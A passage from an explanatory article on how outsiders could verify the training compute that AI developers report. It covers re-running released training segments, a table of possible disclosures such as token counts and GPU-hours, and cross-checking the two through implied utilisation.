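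### What a full release leaves to trust

For now, the strongest public check is a full release such as OLMo, which lets anyone compare the token count in the logs with the data itself. Choi and colleagues went further by running the memorisation test on the Pythia models, which they hadn't trained. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the exact order of the training data.

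Re-running samples is affordable too. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Repeating 1% of that training at 35% utilisation would take around 9,000 H100-hours, or $18,000 at $2 an hour. Outsiders would also need the optimiser state for each checkpoint they start from, because otherwise their first updates would differ from the originals.

Such a check wouldn't cover the rest of the project, so outsiders have to take the Allen Institute's figures for development and synthetic data on trust. Repeating a published segment wouldn't reveal an experiment that the institute left out of its records.

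### What a developer could disclose instead

Few companies will publish their training data, since it may be their main advantage over competitors and could expose them to copyright claims. But much smaller disclosures would still resolve specific unknowns.

| Disclosure | What it would settle | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens for each stage, with text lengths | Most of the compute for pretraining and fine-tuning | Discarded rollouts, synthetic data |
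| GPU-hours for each stage, with chip type and number format | An upper limit for the reported work | Utilisation, work outside the reported hours |
| Loss curve with tokens on the axis | D for pretraining | Post-training, discarded branches |
| A few checkpoints with token counts | A minimum length for the run | Whether the token counts are right |
| Base models, teachers and amount of synthetic text | Which other compute to include | Compute of any undisclosed model |

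The token count is the most useful disclosure for the effort involved. For Kimi K3, it would narrow the estimate of pretraining compute from a nearly threefold range to within a few per cent. Publishing it takes no extra work, because the developer needs the number to plan the run. Secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold it, since Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published token counts while keeping their data private, and Moonshot did so for Kimi K2. A competitor learns how much text a company used, but not where it came from or how the company filtered it.

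GPU-hours are the better choice when post-training is large, because they can include reinforcement learning. They may reveal more about a company's costs and efficiency, especially when combined with a token count.

If a developer publishes both its token count and its GPU-hours, readers can roughly check whether the two are consistent by calculating the utilisation they imply. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply 35%. If Meta had reported only half the tokens, the implied utilisation would have been about 18%, which is suspicious but not impossible, since the figures for Llama 3 8B imply 16%. If Meta had also halved the GPU-hours, the result would have been 35% again, and nobody could have detected the misreporting from these two numbers. To catch that, a regulator would have to compare the GPU-hours with something the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's invoices or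 the data centre's electricity records.
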